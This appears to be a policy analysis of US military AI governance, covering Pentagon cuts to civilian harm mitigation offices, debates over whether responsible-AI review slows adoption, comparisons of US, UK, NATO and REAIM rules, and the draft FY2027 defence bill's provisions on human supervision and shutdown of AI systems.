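In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified the target. News reports about failed strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, along with pressure from civil society groups, led the Pentagon to publish an action plan a year after the Kabul strike. According to Just Security, the plan contains more than 100 actions over four years, including civilian harm teams at the combatant commands. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to handle training and procedures. Congress gave the centre a basis in law, and the Pentagon issued an instruction on civilian harm in December 2023.

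The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was making progress until 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). After February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*, by Ismay and Khan in The New York Times, reported that staff at the Pentagon's civilian harm office soon heard that both their office and the centre would close. By June, the Army had folded the centre into its policy offices. One Army official called this streamlining and another called it "strategic sidelining", according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

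The centre's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the fiscal year that September, according to the Department of War's annual report on the centre (2026). The department calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but its figures show a fall of more than three quarters. It also cut budgets and posts for this work at the combatant commands. The Los Angeles Times reported that the headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people.

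Cutting a review team to one person, as happened at Central Command, can end its reviews without anyone formally abolishing them. Suppose a team has to examine 300 buildings before the first day of a campaign and spends 20 minutes on each. The work takes 100 hours, which is ten hours each for a team of ten but more than 12 eight-hour days for one person. A Central Command commander who wanted the team's advice on every building would have had to start weeks ahead or choose which buildings to leave out.

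The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon might be violating federal law by effectively shutting down parts of a programme that Congress had required. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former chief of harm assessments at the centre nevertheless called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. On the day the report came out, the top US commander in the war with Iran said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database that could have been used to corroborate such reports.

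In a second story, published in July, The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could help nine people review more reports, but they would still need reliable records to check the reports against.

Current and former officials told ProPublica that the original policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. This is plausible, but it is their judgement rather than a measurement. ProPublica also reports that the Pentagon can't formally close the centre without approval from Congress, and that critics say it now exists mostly on paper. Congress did not protect the centre's capacity to do the work. A law that also set a minimum number of posts, a budget and a role in target planning would be harder to get around.

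### Do these offices slow down useful tools?

Hegseth would probably see much of this structure as the problem. In his January 2026 speech, he said that the Pentagon worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and called that unacceptable. He has a point about incentives, because an office that gets blamed when a system fails, but not when soldiers die for lack of one, will tend to say no. Each office can also add a delay, so a tool that must pass through several may reach its users too late.

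GAO replies that responsible AI speeds adoption, because people use a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. The Pentagon likewise argued in its 2022 plan that trust overcomes uncertainty and hesitancy. Officials also said the Responsible AI Division's task was to speed up adoption, partly by removing policy barriers.

The evidence for this is mixed. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser they believed was well tested, so proof of testing seems to help. The four components struggled without the council, which suggests that missing coordination can also cause delays by itself. But the number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools rose steeply in the first half of 2026, while most of the division's posts were probably empty, so distrust evidently didn't hold back everyday tools much.

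GAO's argument is more convincing for systems that can kill people. A clerk who doubts a chatbot can try it on an old report and throw the result away, but a targeting officer cannot safely find out during a real operation whether a system confuses schools with barracks. She has to rely on other people's tests or avoid the system.

The wait for review depends on how many uses an office must review and how many reviewers it has. Suppose a central office had to review all 378 uses, and one person could complete 15 reviews a year. Three people would need more than eight years, and ten would need two and a half. If only 40 of the uses could cause serious harm and the office reviewed only those, three people could finish in under a year. A force that wants to shorten the wait should therefore narrow the list before it cuts staff, because cutting staff without reducing the number of reviews lengthens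 the delay.

Deadlines also help. If the office doesn't respond within two weeks, a system that forecasts maintenance could be approved automatically. A system that nominates targets shouldn't be, because an overworked office would then approve the most dangerous systems by doing nothing. Its overdue review could go automatically to a more senior official, who would have to find staff for it or explain the delay.

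### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

Most of the detailed US rules apply to weapons rather than systems that give advice. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It is binding within the Pentagon, whose own officials check compliance, but it doesn't cover decision-support systems. Software that sends a target to a pilot for final confirmation can therefore probably avoid the senior review it would face if it fired by itself.

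For decision support, the Pentagon relies largely on the six tenets. Czyz told NPR that these come from a memo, not a department instruction, although staff understand them to be important. The January 2026 strategy also says that responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This removes a supplier's terms of use as another rule that could have delayed or stopped a system.

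The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up the AI testing sandbox and the evaluation team. According to War on the Rocks, neither existed in August 2026. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, but that provision requires no similar notice for decision support. The Barrier Removal Board can waive safeguards that exist only as policy. Safeguards in an act of Congress are safer from the board, but the civilian harm centre and the missed deadlines show that a department can also fail to carry out a law.

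Britain's rules distinguish less sharply between weapons and systems that give advice. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy, covers AI throughout defence, including decision support, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. The policy is binding inside the ministry, which mostly checks its own compliance.

NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also cover more than weapons. Under the principle of governability, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is close to the power to halt discussed above. The principles are a political commitment, and each member state decides how to apply them.

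International law already applies to decisions made with AI, because the duty to verify a target holds whatever tools the staff use. States have made less progress on new rules. A group of government experts that meets at the UN in Geneva had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, but that subject doesn't cover most decision support. The UN General Assembly discusses military AI more broadly, but its resolutions on military AI don't bind states.

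A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), also deals with decision support. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

| Rule | Covers decision support? | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Yes | Yes, as international law | Each state, sometimes courts or UN investigators |
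| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Senior Pentagon officials |
| The Pentagon's six tenets | Yes | No, according to GAO's Czyz | Mainly the components |
| US defence act for 2026 | In part | Yes, as US law | Congress |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, inside the UK ministry | Mostly the ministry |
| NATO's principles | Yes | Politically | Each member state |
| REAIM principles | Yes | No | Each endorsing state |

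The table shows a gap between what the rules cover and how they are enforced. The duty to verify targets is binding and broad, but it does not address expiry dates, seeded cases or who may switch off a system. The rules that come closer to these details are either internal policies, which the same department writes and checks, or promises between states.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would turn some of these policies into law. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the main text. In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

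The draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe for manual control and would have to keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much like the incident reporting office described above. The operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft would also bar AI from ever deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

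These provisions cover autonomous weapons and military AI, but their effect on Maven depends on how the final text defines the systems covered. If the definition covers only systems that can fire, the record-keeping rule will not apply to most of the software that helps build target lists. A person stands between Maven's recommendation and the weapon, so Congress would have to name decision-support systems explicitly to be sure of including Maven.

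The bill's future was still uncertain in early December. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 14 July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its version, short of the 60 votes required. Committee staff from both chambers have been negotiating a compromise since then.

*Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package of bills that might include the defence act. Thune said the text might come out that weekend, so it was not yet clear whether the AI provisions had survived. The main public dispute was over funding for offensive operations against Iran, which some Democrats want to end. *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran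 war funding* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reports that leading Republicans disagree about whether to accept any limits.

If Congress doesn't enact the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill expires and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. In September, he, Coons and Senator Mark Warner wrote that they were increasingly concerned about agencies putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants more public testimony from senior officials and plans to restore its subcommittee on oversight and investigations.
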